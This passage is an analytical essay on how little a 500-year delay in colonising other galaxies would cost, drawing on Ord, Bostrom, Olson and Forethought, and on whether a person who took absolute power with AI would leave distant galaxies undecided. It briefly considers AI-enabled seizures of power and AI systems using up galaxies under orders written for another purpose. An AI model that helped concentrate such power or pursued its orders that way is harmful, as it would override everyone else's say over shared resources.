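| Starting risk | Ordinary death rate, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discounting |
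|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years |

The cure cuts the death rate to a thirty-fifth, but it lengthens the waits by a factor of about five at most when the discount rate stays at 3%. This is partly because most of the easy safety gains come early, and partly because someone who discounts at 3% a year was already losing more to impatience than to death, and the cure does not reduce impatience. Bostrom adds that even people who never died could do best by launching without an extremely long delay, if they expected a much better life afterwards, discounted the future noticeably and could still expect safety to improve.

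A simpler calculation with his formulas shows the effect of impatience more clearly. Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of failure, this risk falls by 10% a year, and life afterwards would be twice as good. A patient person with an ordinary death rate should wait about six months. If medicine cut their yearly chance of death to one in 1,400, they should wait 39 years. If they also discounted the future at 3% a year, they should wait only about five years.

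Even these waits are based on higher stakes than a controller sending ships would face. In Bostrom's model, a failed launch kills everyone, whereas a fleet with bad instructions would ruin distant galaxies that a controller with personal aims would never visit. The launch would also have to improve the controller's own life, and it's not obvious how it could. If the controller shared the solar system's energy equally among eight billion people, each would have about an eighth as much as all the sunlight now reaching Earth. Until somebody finds a personal use for more than that, neither a selfish controller nor one devoted to people alive today needs other galaxies.

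A controller might take power while still able to die of old age. Bostrom expects many medical advances to need long clinical trials and then time to spread around the world, so a cure might not come immediately even with near-AGI systems. An old or ill controller would have strong reasons to hurry during this period, and might risk everybody else's lives to get a cure sooner. A benevolent controller would hurry too, because about 170,000 people die every day. But both would be hurrying to improve medicine, which they could do without expanding into space. The galaxies would recede at the same slow rate however long the medical research took.

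After the cure, a controller might still want to hurry because it feared losing power, a fear that has little to do with its lifespan. It might also be impatient, but then it would seek pleasures much closer than Andromeda. It could still die from accidents or violence. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, it would have a 30% chance of dying during a 500-year reflection, so a controller that badly wanted to see the first ships leave would have reason to send them well before the 500 years were over.

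If a controller were free of all these pressures, the argument from the small cost of delay might move it even if it were completely selfish. Suppose it lived as software with backups in many places, didn't discount the future, and wanted as much matter as possible to build itself a larger mind. Resources would then have linear value for it, as they do for an impartial maximizer, and it would give up one ten-millionth of them for a 1% improvement in how it used the rest. It would still have to decide what counted as its own mind. Parts of a mind in different galaxies would take millions of years to exchange a thought, so it might want only the roughly 2 billion galaxies from which a ship could return. It could spend much of the 500-year delay deciding whether a copy of itself in one of the other galaxies would be itself or someone else.

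## How much is physically lost in each year of delay

Every calculation so far has used Ord's loss rate of one part in five billion a year. That rate covers only the recession of galaxies, and it assumes one model of how space expands. A delay might also waste starlight or lose territory to an alien civilization already on its way. Astronomers have found some evidence against the model.

### Where one part in five billion comes from

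Cosmologists often work with a map that stretches along with space, so that every distance on it is the distance today. Galaxies outside the Local Group stay almost still on this map, and the boundary of the affectable universe closes in past them. A light signal that leaves a year late misses a year of travel, which at today's scale is one light year on the map. The radius of 16.5 billion light years therefore shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast:

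3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 parts in ten billion.

Each year of delay loses one part in 5.5 billion of the affectable universe, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He calculates that the affectable universe holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion. The unrounded figures give a loss of about three galaxies a year.

The loss of three galaxies a year is only an average. Gravity binds many galaxies into groups and clusters, and all the members of a cluster pass out of reach at about the same time. The nearest large cluster has around 1,000 galaxies, so losing one of that size would equal more than 300 years of average losses.

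The fraction lost each year hardly changes over time. As space stretches, a light year covers less of the map, so the boundary closes in more slowly, but the region inside it also shrinks. The yearly fraction is three divided by the true distance to the boundary at that time, in light years. Ord finds that this distance rises only from 16.5 to about 17.3 billion light years, so the yearly loss falls from 1.8 to 1.7 parts in ten billion of whatever is left. At this rate, half of the galaxies still within reach drop out roughly every four billion years, and a billion-year delay loses about 17%, a little less than the 20% in Ord's rounded table.

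The share lost with each year of delay doesn't change for slower ships either, if they keep up their speed. A ship that keeps up half the speed of light can reach half as far, 8.25 billion light years, but its boundary also closes in half as fast. For slow ships that coast, the same equations give a loss of about 1.7 parts in ten billion for each year of delay.

This works only if galaxies are spread evenly. Cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread on scales above about 300 million light years, and a ship must travel at about 2% of light speed to cover that distance. A controller with ships that slow could reach perhaps 160,000 galaxies and would lose access to one every 35,000 years on average, so it would probably lose none during a 500-year wait. Ord suggests that even ships too slow to escape the Milky Way directly might get out by moving outwards in stages, to places where the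 galaxy's gravity is weaker, or by hopping between stars that drift in the space between galaxies.

Using the speed of light as the limit is only a slight exaggeration, at least in theory. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated the path of a crewed rocket that always accelerates at one Earth gravity. After about 23 years on board, the expansion of space keeps the rocket from gaining more momentum. But by then it is moving so close to light speed that the crew could cover 99% of the greatest possible distance in about a century of their own time, while some 70 billion years passed outside. Nobody knows how to power such a rocket or protect it from dust in space.

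### How the estimates compare

Other people have put the yearly loss at different values, partly because they were measuring different things.

| Source | Yearly loss, in parts per ten billion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.8 | Share of galaxies that pass out of reach |
| Christiano | 10 | A guess at the share of all value lost |
| Bostrom | at most 10 | Implied by trading over 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk |
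| EA Forum | 1 | What to expect from the age of the universe, before looking at any evidence |

Bostrom's figure is a ceiling, because he said the percentage point was worth *over* 10 million years.

The last figure comes from the entry on astronomical waste in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia. The universe is about 10 billion years old. If some natural process were destroying a noticeable share of its resources every million years, little would be left by now. So it is reasonable to expect a loss of no more than about one part in ten billion a year. The entry credits this argument to a 2013 post by Christiano, whose guess in the later discussion with Finnveden was ten times higher. Neither figure was meant to be precise.

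The argument from age is a useful check. It agrees with Ord's estimate to within a factor of two because the expansion rate of space determines both how old the universe is and how far light can still travel. However, it does not rule out a process that began recently. For example, an alien fleet that set out 100 million years ago would have had no effect on most of cosmic history.

If the true rate were one part in a billion a year, the highest in the table, a 500-year wait would lose one part in two million. That is five times the loss on Ord's figure. An improvement of 0.00005% would make up for it.

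### The starlight that nobody collects

The Milky Way will never recede from us, but its stars are burning fuel now. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, turning about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on what other energy sources the controller can use. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight. Matter that falls into a black hole through the hot disc around it gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If a controller could build a power plant that worked this way, a year of wasted sunlight would be only about one part in 800 billion of the energy it could get from the Sun. Nobody can build one yet, and most of the universe's matter may be unusable, because about 98% of it is dark matter and thin gas between galaxies.

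If starlight is instead the only usable energy, a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of the Sun's remaining light, because the Sun has about five billion years left. This happens to equal Ord's loss rate. For the whole Milky Way, assuming 100 billion stars of half the Sun's mass and Ord's figure for the galaxy's brightness, a year's delay wastes at least 1.4 parts in ten billion.

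That applies only to galaxies the controller could reach soon. A ship at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90% of them. If it leaves a year late, it arrives a year late and misses the starlight emitted during that year. By then stars like the Sun will mostly have burned out, but the smallest red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years, so a year's delay would waste something like one part in a trillion of the remaining light.

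So even a controller that could use only starlight would, if it cared about all the galaxies, lose far more from galaxies receding out of reach than from stars burning. If it cared only about the Milky Way, its only loss would be from burning, at most a few parts in ten billion a year. Bostrom's enormous counts of lost lives come from the burning of stars. They are large because there are so many stars, even though the stars are running out slowly.

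### Alien borders

Ord's figure is for a reachable universe with no other civilizations. If another civilization is already expanding, each year of delay lets it take another year's worth of territory.

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied the border between two civilizations that expand at the same speed and keep whichever galaxies they reach first. He argues that self-copying spacecraft would fill a galaxy in less time than they would take to travel to the next, so few galaxies would be shared. The border then runs through the points that both reach at the same moment. If the alien frontier is two billion light years away when the controller launches, the two fleets meet a billion light years out.

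If the controller waits a year and the aliens travel at nearly the speed of light, their frontier comes one light year closer and the meeting point half a light year closer. With a border a billion light years away in every direction, the yearly loss is

3 × 0.5 / 1 billion = 1.5 parts in a billion,

or about eight times Ord's rate. If the alien *frontier* is a billion light years away at launch, the border will form at half that distance and the loss is 3 parts in a billion. Both sums assume that the aliens close in evenly from all sides. Where two fleets meet at an angle, the border retreats by more than half a light year, so a few separate rivals would cost somewhat more.

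Speed doesn't cancel here as it does for receding galaxies, so at half the speed of light, both losses halve. The yearly share lost also depends on how far away the border is. If it is more than about eight billion light years away, the share is smaller than Ord's figure, because the aliens would have taken the outermost galaxies whatever the controller did.

Olson's main case is a young civilization that is about to expand when it sees a distant rival just starting to expand. The rival's light has taken billions of years to arrive, and the rival's ships have been following close behind that light. The table below applies his formula to a rival first seen three billion light years away.

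| Speed of both civilizations | Territory left, compared with having no rival | Loss per year of further delay | Loss over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 35% | 0.5 parts in a billion | 0.2 parts in a million |
| 90% | 6% | 3 parts in a billion | 1.6 parts in a million |
| 99% | 0.6% | 33 parts in a billion | 17 parts in a million |

Above a certain speed, faster ships leave the controller with less territory, because its rival has had them for longer. At 99% of light speed, the controller has lost more than 99% of its territory before it makes any decision. But a 500-year wait would lose only 17 millionths of what remains, and a plan that was 0.002% better would make up for that. Seeing two rivals could be worse. If they appeared three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, a civilization expanding faster than about 76% of light speed would meet a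 rival's border in every direction, so the receding edge of the universe would not matter to it.

Olson argues that such aliens must be rare, because otherwise some would probably have reached us already, so any that exist are almost certainly very far away. Hanson takes their existence more seriously in a model he helped to develop, published in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. The model explains this by supposing that "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and keep what they take, will eventually fill space, so any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved before they arrived. The model has three adjustable numbers, each of which the data fix to within about a factor of four, and uses them to estimate how long it will be before we meet or see aliens. A controller who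 believed the model should use the loss rate for a border rather than Ord's.

The empty sky is only modest evidence against expanding aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that a survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies whose starlight had largely turned into waste heat, as would happen if a civilization were using it, and found no obvious cases. That is evidence against conspicuous civilizations but not discreet ones. Ord shows that expanding aliens could stay invisible by delaying any detectable activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity could no longer get ahead of their ships. Even aliens that didn't hide would give us little warning. If they travelled at half the speed of light, they would already be halfway here when we first saw them, and at nearly light speed they would arrive almost as soon as we saw them.

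For an impartial maximizer, the loss also depends on what the aliens do with their galaxies. If they fill a galaxy with lives half as good as those the controller had planned, only half its value is lost. The loss rates above assume that the aliens produce nothing of value.

### If dark energy is fading

The boundary of the affectable universe, which cosmologists call the future event horizon, exists only if the universe's expansion is accelerating (*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2*, 2026).

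The number of galaxies ships can reach depends on *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. The standard model of cosmology sets *w* at exactly −1 forever. If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion of space still accelerates, though more gently, and ships can reach only a finite number of galaxies. If *w* stays above −1/3, there is no limit. When Ord was writing, the best estimates put *w* within about 10% of −1. Changing *w* in his equations gives these radii.

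| *w*, if constant | Radius of the affectable universe, in billions of light years | Yearly loss, in parts per ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| −0.6 | 42 | 0.7 |
| −1/3 or higher | no limit | none |

Heyl's rocket calculations show the same trend. With *w* at −1, light from the farthest galaxy a crew could visit reaches us with its wavelength stretched by a factor of 2.7. The factor rises to 84 if *w* is −0.6, and light stretched that much was emitted before any galaxies had formed.

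If *w* were below −1, dark energy would grow until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, in an event called the Big Rip. At −1.1, this would be more than 100 billion years away, so a year's delay would use up less than one part in 100 billion of the time remaining.

The newest evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures how fast space has expanded at different times. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, and DESI uses that spacing as a ruler. Its team usually describes dark energy with a formula in which *w* changes linearly as space expands. *ΛCDM* (2025) puts the evidence for change at three to four standard deviations when the team combines its data with measurements of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. *An Interplay Between Fractional Calculus and Holographic Dark Energy* (2026)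 gives only two to three for some combinations, and physicists normally want five before they claim a discovery.

In the version that fits best, *w* was about −1.7 long ago, crossed −1 when the universe was two-thirds of its present size, and is still rising. Such dark energy is already fading. For example, if *w* is −0.75 today and rises by 0.075 each time distances grow by a tenth of their present size, the expansion would stop accelerating in about six billion years, when distances were about 1.45 times what they are today. These numbers are among the values that are hard to tell apart using DESI's measurements alone. Once the acceleration stopped, light could eventually reach any galaxy. A controller who waited 500 years would reach each galaxy 500 years later, or slightly more, but would lose none permanently.

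There are good reasons not to rely on this. The formula describes the past, and *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) warns that it can give unphysical results when extended into the far future. Here it sends *w* to ever larger positive values. *ΛCDM* calls the behaviour surprising "to say the least", since we would have to be living just after dark energy suddenly appeared and while it was disappearing. DESI has since completed a map of nearly 47 million galaxies and quasars, which should allow more precise tests.

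Even an endless supply of galaxies wouldn't provide endless resources. Ord expects that ships travelling for long enough would find that most matter had decayed before they arrived. They would also eventually meet other civilizations, however rare, so a controller's territory would end at a border with them instead of at a horizon. If that border were 100 billion light years away, a year's delay would lose about 1.5 parts in 100 billion, a twelfth of Ord's rate.

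These considerations give a controller some reason to wait. Ord's figure could plausibly overstate the loss from delay by more than it could understate it. An impartial maximizer with linear value should also give extra weight to the possibility that acceleration ends, because there is most to gain in that case, and waiting would also lose the least. Astronomers could use the 500 years to find out whether there is a deadline at all.

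### Lost, or only later?

Any galaxy that passes out of reach during a delay is permanently lost. The delay's other effects might only postpone the same events, which an impartial maximizer doesn't mind.

The difference comes down to Ord's distinction between a future that ends on a fixed date and one whose end moves back with the delay. Let *v*₀ be the value that exists each year at the time of the delay, and *v*_end the value each year at the close of history. If the date is fixed, a year's delay loses about

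*v*_end − *v*₀.

For a civilization spread over billions of galaxies, that is an immense amount, but it doesn't grow with the length of the future. If the end moves back too, the delay adds about *v*₀, one more year of life as it is now. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares hurrying in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. By the same analogy, waiting is like playing an early track twice.

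Whether a controller's settlers lose anything by arriving late depends largely on what they live on. Suppose a galaxy contains fuel for a trillion years of good lives and the settlers decide when to burn it. If they arrive 500 years late, the fuel runs out 500 years late and the same number of people will have lived. If they live on starlight, which streams away whether or not anyone is there, 500 years of those lives never happen, which is one part in two billion of a trillion-year total. Ord notes in a footnote that each new place might provide either a steady stream of value or a fixed stock of materials to use up. The lost lives Bostrom describes come from a steady stream, since his settlers would reach their full numbers sooner if they started earlier, while the stars would go out on the same schedule. A controller that planned to store everything for the cold far future, as the aestivation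 hypothesis suggests, would have a fixed stock.

On the second view, nearly all the remaining loss comes from galaxies receding out of reach, because all their resources then become unavailable.

Forethought lists exhausted resources, nuclear war and slow decay from accumulated bureaucracy among the endings whose timing depends on how fast a civilization moves. Bureaucracy is a harder case for a controller. If its institutions began to decay the day it took power, they would keep decaying while it reflected. For a regime that could hold together for only 10,000 years, a 500-year wait would take up 5% of its life, and it would never do what it had planned for its last 500 years. This matters most for a controller that has to keep directing its settlements. One whose settlements could look after themselves might not mind what happened to the government at home.

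### How wrong the figure would have to be

At Ord's rate, a 500-year wait loses one part in ten million. Losing 1% over the same period would require very different physics or a very different controller.

| Source of loss | What would make 500 years cost 1% |
|---|---|
| Receding galaxies | A boundary 150,000 light years away, instead of 16.5 billion |
| Aliens on all sides | A border 75,000 light years away |
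| Starlight, with nothing else to use | Stars that burn out within 50,000 years |
| A fixed end to everything of value | An end within 50,000 years |
| Discounting | A rate of 0.002% a year |

The DESI results come nowhere near meeting the condition in the first row, and even the brightest stars, which burn out quickly, last millions of years. The conditions in the last two rows are much easier to meet, and neither depends on receding galaxies, since a controller can expect a short future or be slightly impatient in any universe.

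An alien border 75,000 light years away is physically possible, but it would mean that the aliens' frontier is now 150,000 light years from here and about to enter the Milky Way. If they had set out from more than 15 million light years away at 99% of light speed, the first light from their expansion would already have reached Earth, and astronomers would have missed it only if the aliens had hidden their work. A controller in that position would have little beyond its own galaxy to make decisions about, and its ships would have to hurry to keep even that.

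## Whether a self-interested controller would leave the rest undecided

A single galaxy is about one part in 20 billion of the affectable universe, roughly the share that recedes out of reach every three months at Ord's loss rate. A selfish controller could take the whole Milky Way for itself this year and leave 99.999999995% of the galaxies untouched. If it also cared a little about what became of the others, it could leave them undecided for 500 years without postponing anything it wanted for itself. The argument from the small cost of delay would then give it almost as strong a reason to wait as it gives an impartial maximizer.

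Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why great wealth might have this effect. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants. A tenth house usually adds much less to a person's life than the first, but saving a thousandth person does about as much good as saving the first. Someone only slightly altruistic would therefore spend mostly on themselves while poor, and mostly on others once they were billions of times richer.

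A small calculation shows how slight the altruism could be. Suppose, as before, that a controller values having *x* star systems to itself at *x* / (*x* + 1), so that 1 is the most it could ever get from personal use. Let *w* be the value it puts on the best possible use of all 10²² reachable systems by others, and suppose it values the use of some of them in proportion. It should keep systems for itself until the next one would be worth as much in other hands:

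1/(*x* + 1)² = *w* / 10²².

The answer is about 10¹¹ / √*w* systems.

| Weight on others' use (*w*) | Systems it keeps | Share of the total | Largest personal loss it would accept to make the rest 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10¹² | 1 in 10 billion, or about two galaxies | 1 part in 10,000 |
| One millionth | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million, or about 200 galaxies | 1 part in 100 million |
| One trillionth | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100,000, or about 200,000 galaxies | 1 part in 100 trillion |

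Even with a weight *w* of one trillionth, the controller gives up 99.999% of the galaxies. The controller should be as willing to wait as an impartial maximizer, because a small *w* shrinks the loss from receding galaxies and the gain from reflection in the same proportion. A 500-year wait is still worthwhile if it leads to even a one-in-ten-million improvement in how the galaxies the controller gives up are used.

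The last column shows how little it would take to change this. With a weight of one millionth, the controller wouldn't risk more than one part in 100 million of its own satisfaction to make the rest of the universe 1% better. If it thought leaving the galaxies undecided for 500 years raised the chance of a ruinous coup by more than one in 100 million, it would decide today. So slight concern might be enough to make a controller give the galaxies away, but the controller would leave them undecided only if waiting were almost perfectly safe and hardly any trouble.

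The controller also has to be unsure what would be best. Philosophers say that someone promotes the good *de dicto* if they want to do whatever is best and would change course on learning that something else was better. Someone who loves forests for their own sake, and also happens to think they are good, doesn't fit this description. A controller that wanted to fill the other galaxies with forests might be generous, but it would have little to reflect on beyond how to do so.

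Forethought suspects that most people today would reject open-ended reflection on the good, or expect it not to change their views. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present.

### Aims that use up everything

The split between personal and remaining resources fails if the controller's own wants have no limit. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves, twice as much as 1,000. Forethought also imagines people who collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or who want ever more shrines to themselves.

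The online post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that a longer life may be a want of this kind. It grants that luxuries such as extra rooms in a mansion soon lose their appeal. But a mind needs usable energy to keep running, and 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much of it as one, so their owner could live about 1,000 times as long. A controller that valued every extra year equally would keep everything. It might still reflect for 500 years, but only about how to make its own life longer or better. It is hard to say whether anyone would want this. A single small star can shine for trillions of years, so the controller would have to care a great deal about living even longer than that.

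A controller that wanted every galaxy to worship its god would also have none to spare. It might wait to build better ships, since reaching one ten-millionth more galaxies would make up for a 500-year delay, but it wouldn't use the time to question its creed. Forethought expects some people to act only on reflection that couldn't lead them away from a starting belief, such as environmentalism, a particular religion or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. To anyone who thought the creed mistaken, the delay would make the outcome slightly worse, because the controller would reach more galaxies.

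A controller that wanted to outdo everyone else could need very few galaxies. Sharing the galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person two or three, so a controller that wanted ten times as much as anyone else would need only about 25. It could leave the use of nearly all the other galaxies undecided, provided it limited how much anyone else could eventually receive. But if the controller were a group, and two of its members each wanted more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, they might keep claiming galaxies until none remained.

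### Reasons to settle the matter early

Some controllers would care about other galaxies only if they could see what became of them. A mortal controller would live to see results only from the nearest stars, and even an immortal one could never get a report from about nine-tenths of the galaxies in the affectable universe. For this kind of controller, *w* is zero wherever it can't watch. It would direct its generosity to something nearby and have no reason to reflect on the rest.

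A controller might not care how most of the universe's resources are used. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* expects cosmic resources to far exceed what could improve the lives of people now living, which leaves the question of what to do with the remainder, such as creating new people. An indifferent controller need not answer it. The controller might never launch a ship, in which case everything outside the Local Group would eventually recede out of reach and nobody would have reflected in the meantime. Or it might leave the question to officials or AI systems, who could have strong views of their own. If they cared about doing good and were allowed to think, the result might be as good as deliberate reflection. If they were following orders written for another purpose, such as gathering materials for the controller's defences, they might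 use up the galaxies without anybody having chosen that.

A self-interested controller who is indifferent to expansion can also come to oppose it. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who might oppose a very large future to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new housing nearby. Existing people might fear that a large future would lower their own welfare. A controller with that fear would forbid expansion, and would see a period of reflection as a threat because it might lead to a decision to expand.

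Fear of losing power is probably the most common reason a controller would refuse to leave the rest undecided. A commenter on the *Contra* post writes that "property is power." Whoever finally decided how to use 20 billion galaxies would command vastly more energy than a controller that had kept only one. Even the advisers reflecting on the decision could become a rival government. Ships that had claimed galaxies and were waiting for instructions might obey a usurper, so a controller might prefer to issue final orders that nobody, including itself, could change.

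Caring about the galaxies also gives other people something to threaten. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't mind cruelty to animals but Bob does, so she could extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. Similarly, a rebel with a few ships could threaten to fill a distant galaxy with suffering unless the controller gave up some of its power. A controller indifferent to that suffering would ignore the threat. Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that public writing on them is scarce partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

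### Self-interest and trade in *Better Futures*

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives figures for Forethought's case for improving the future as well as securing it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value, which is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of that best value, and guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would add 72%.

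*Convergence and Compromise*, a paper in this series, examines whether people who pursue only their own interests might produce a very good future by accident. Material wealth is an encouraging precedent. Few people in history have worked to make the whole world rich, but trade and cooperation among people seeking their own gain have made it far richer.

Forethought doubts that the precedent carries over. Selfish people have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and some reason to create bad ones, such as those of digital servants. The best possible experiences might also be so strange that nobody alive today could have them and remain the same person, so no one would pursue them out of self-interest. The hopeful view is more plausible if goodness is a property of experience that people recognise when they encounter it, because self-interest would then lead everyone towards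 the same valuable experiences. Forethought sees some merit in this but advises against confidence. The hopeful view is even weaker with a single controller. In markets, selfish people benefit one another because each needs something from the others, but a controller with AI labour may need nothing from anyone.

Forethought considers trade between people with different aims more promising. If most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants the greatest total happiness, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes a similar bargain in which current human values govern the space around us and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

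These bargains work only if some people want the distant galaxies less than others do. When both parties want as many as they can get, for different purposes, they have little to exchange. People who worship different gods, for example, may agree about nearly everything and still have no use for a galaxy devoted half to each. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with their resources as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, and everybody with limited wants sold their distant galaxies, the altruists might end up with about 1% of them. A controller drawn at random from the same population would have only a 0.1% chance of being such an altruist. Shared power would then do about ten times as much good on average as giving one random person absolute power, unless selfish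 controllers also left their spare galaxies for good uses.

A controller with absolute power would also have no one to trade with. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right views. An indifferent controller might sell 19 billion galaxies for very little, but only if someone else had something it wanted.

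Promises about galaxies would also be hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines that Earl, under a bargain with Andy, has filled part of his territory for two million years with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If Andy cheats, Earl can stop, but Andy has already had most of the benefit, and the news may take even longer to reach anyone else who might trade with Andy. The proposed remedy is superintelligent surveillance on every probe. A controller could install this before launch more easily than rival owners could agree on it, so it could at least make its own gift binding.

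### The dispute over owning galaxies

Nobody knows whether a single controller will exist, and some writers expect a small class of owners instead. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once AI can replace all labour, inequality will stop correcting itself. Extra machines now raise wages because they need people to run them. Without that effect, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most. They see a steep worldwide tax on capital as almost the only way to prevent this, unless the rich become "unprecedentedly philanthropic". Introducing the essay, Patel wrote that the descendants of today's most patient AI investors could control all the galaxies.

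Patient owners would also lose the least by waiting to decide how to use the galaxies. Forethought notes that altruists have a reason to save more than other people do, because saving lets them help more people later. But a patient owner could still be selfish or devoted to a misguided ideology.

The *Contra* post makes a related argument about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the post, people in the scenario's epilogue receive claims to resources in space and can sell them, so the rich buy up galaxies while everyone else remains wealthy by today's standards. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few buyers took control within a decade. It proposes forbidding people to sell their shares of space.

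Both sides have also suggested releasing the galaxies in stages, which would deliberately leave most of them undecided. One idea from the scenario's side is to hand out a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. If the dates kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would wait ten billion years, and the schedule would lose about 10% of the galaxies, nearly all from the last two instalments. The *Contra* post would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and each further shell of 1,000 light years later. Releasing one shell a year would lose about 0.3% of the galaxies, and releasing one a century would lose about a quarter. Either schedule would lose almost nothing if it began with the outermost galaxies, though people would presumably want the nearest first.

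Other critics think the whole discussion is fanciful because property lasts only while somebody can enforce it, so neither a superintelligent AI nor a person who commanded one would have to honour anybody's shares. Others reply that a small group in control of an AI might divide space among its members and have later AI systems guard the borders. *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, criticises economic arguments about AI for often depending on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. It jokes that the worst case on that shoreline is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. The joke assumes that people who owned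 galaxies would be as generous with them as they had promised to be with money.

### How much people care about very large or distant goods

There is little evidence on that assumption, because nobody has ever controlled resources on the scale of a galaxy. The closest comparison may be what billionaires do with money they can't easily spend. Forethought estimates their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5% a year, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought adds that richer people don't seem to give a noticeably larger share than others, and may even give a smaller share within rich countries.

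A controller that set aside 6% of the galaxies would leave 1.2 billion of them for others. That is an enormous gift, but 6% is far less than the 99.999% that the calculation gives for a person with almost no altruism. Either most billionaires care even less about others than that person does, or their personal wants don't run out as quickly as the calculation assumes. They may also enjoy owning and running things, which would make a controller like them less willing to share.

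But the 6% figure comes from dividing one rough estimate by another, and it doesn't show what happens to the other 94%. Billionaires presumably reinvest much of that, which leaves its eventual use undecided. They could be doing with companies roughly what proponents of the argument hope a controller would do with galaxies, although reinvesting also increases their power. Gifts to charity needn't be impartial, so even the 6% may overstate billionaires' impartial concern.

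In one survey that asked more directly about the value of size, 403 people compared a smaller civilisation with a larger one, after reading that neither had problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Of these, 125 were indifferent and 74 strongly preferred the smaller one. The most common reasons among the 74 were that the smaller civilisation would have more resources (25 people) or be less crowded (22). Ten mentioned overpopulation and eight the environment. Many of them had evidently not accepted the terms of the question, so their answers are weak evidence of how they value extra lives. The indifference of the other 125 is harder to explain this way. If nearly a third of people really see no value in a larger population, a controller drawn from among them might have no use for most of the galaxies. It could still care about preventing suffering in them, which the survey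 didn't measure.

One online estimate puts the auction price of an average distant galaxy between $250 and $25,000 in today's money. The upper figure is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure assumes that a later government would cancel the sales if a few people bought galaxies for much less. Since no such market exists, the estimate is a guess and doesn't show what anybody would pay.

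### Whether the person in charge would resemble everybody else

These figures describe billionaires and members of the public, and people who seize absolute power may be different. One argument is that they would be worse, because taking over a country has historically favoured manipulative and ruthless people, some of whom enjoyed cruelty, and a struggle for the whole world might favour them even more. Such a person would have little of the impartial concern that the split requires. They would also no longer have to defend their views in public, and having to do so is one way that people's moral views have improved.

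The reply is that AI could change what kind of person takes power. A takeover that relied on AI systems might require less political scheming, less desire to dominate others and more technical foresight. It might also favour people who had grasped how much was at stake in space, and they would be more likely than most to have thought about distant galaxies. People who argue this way also doubt that the average person's values are a high standard, and expect AI-generated persuasion to damage public debate even if nobody seizes power. Neither side has good data, because past dictators ruled single countries and took power without AI.

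The offers that would-be rulers refuse may be better evidence of their motives. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that people with different values who compete for power may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. For someone with easily satisfied wants, a guaranteed galaxy of 100 billion stars is within one part in 100 billion of the maximum on the scale used above, while a 90% chance of owning the universe is worth only 0.9. They should accept the galaxy and let others decide the rest. Someone who turned down a trustworthy offer like that to keep fighting for everything would almost certainly have aims that a single galaxy couldn't satisfy, and would be unlikely to leave the rest undecided after winning.

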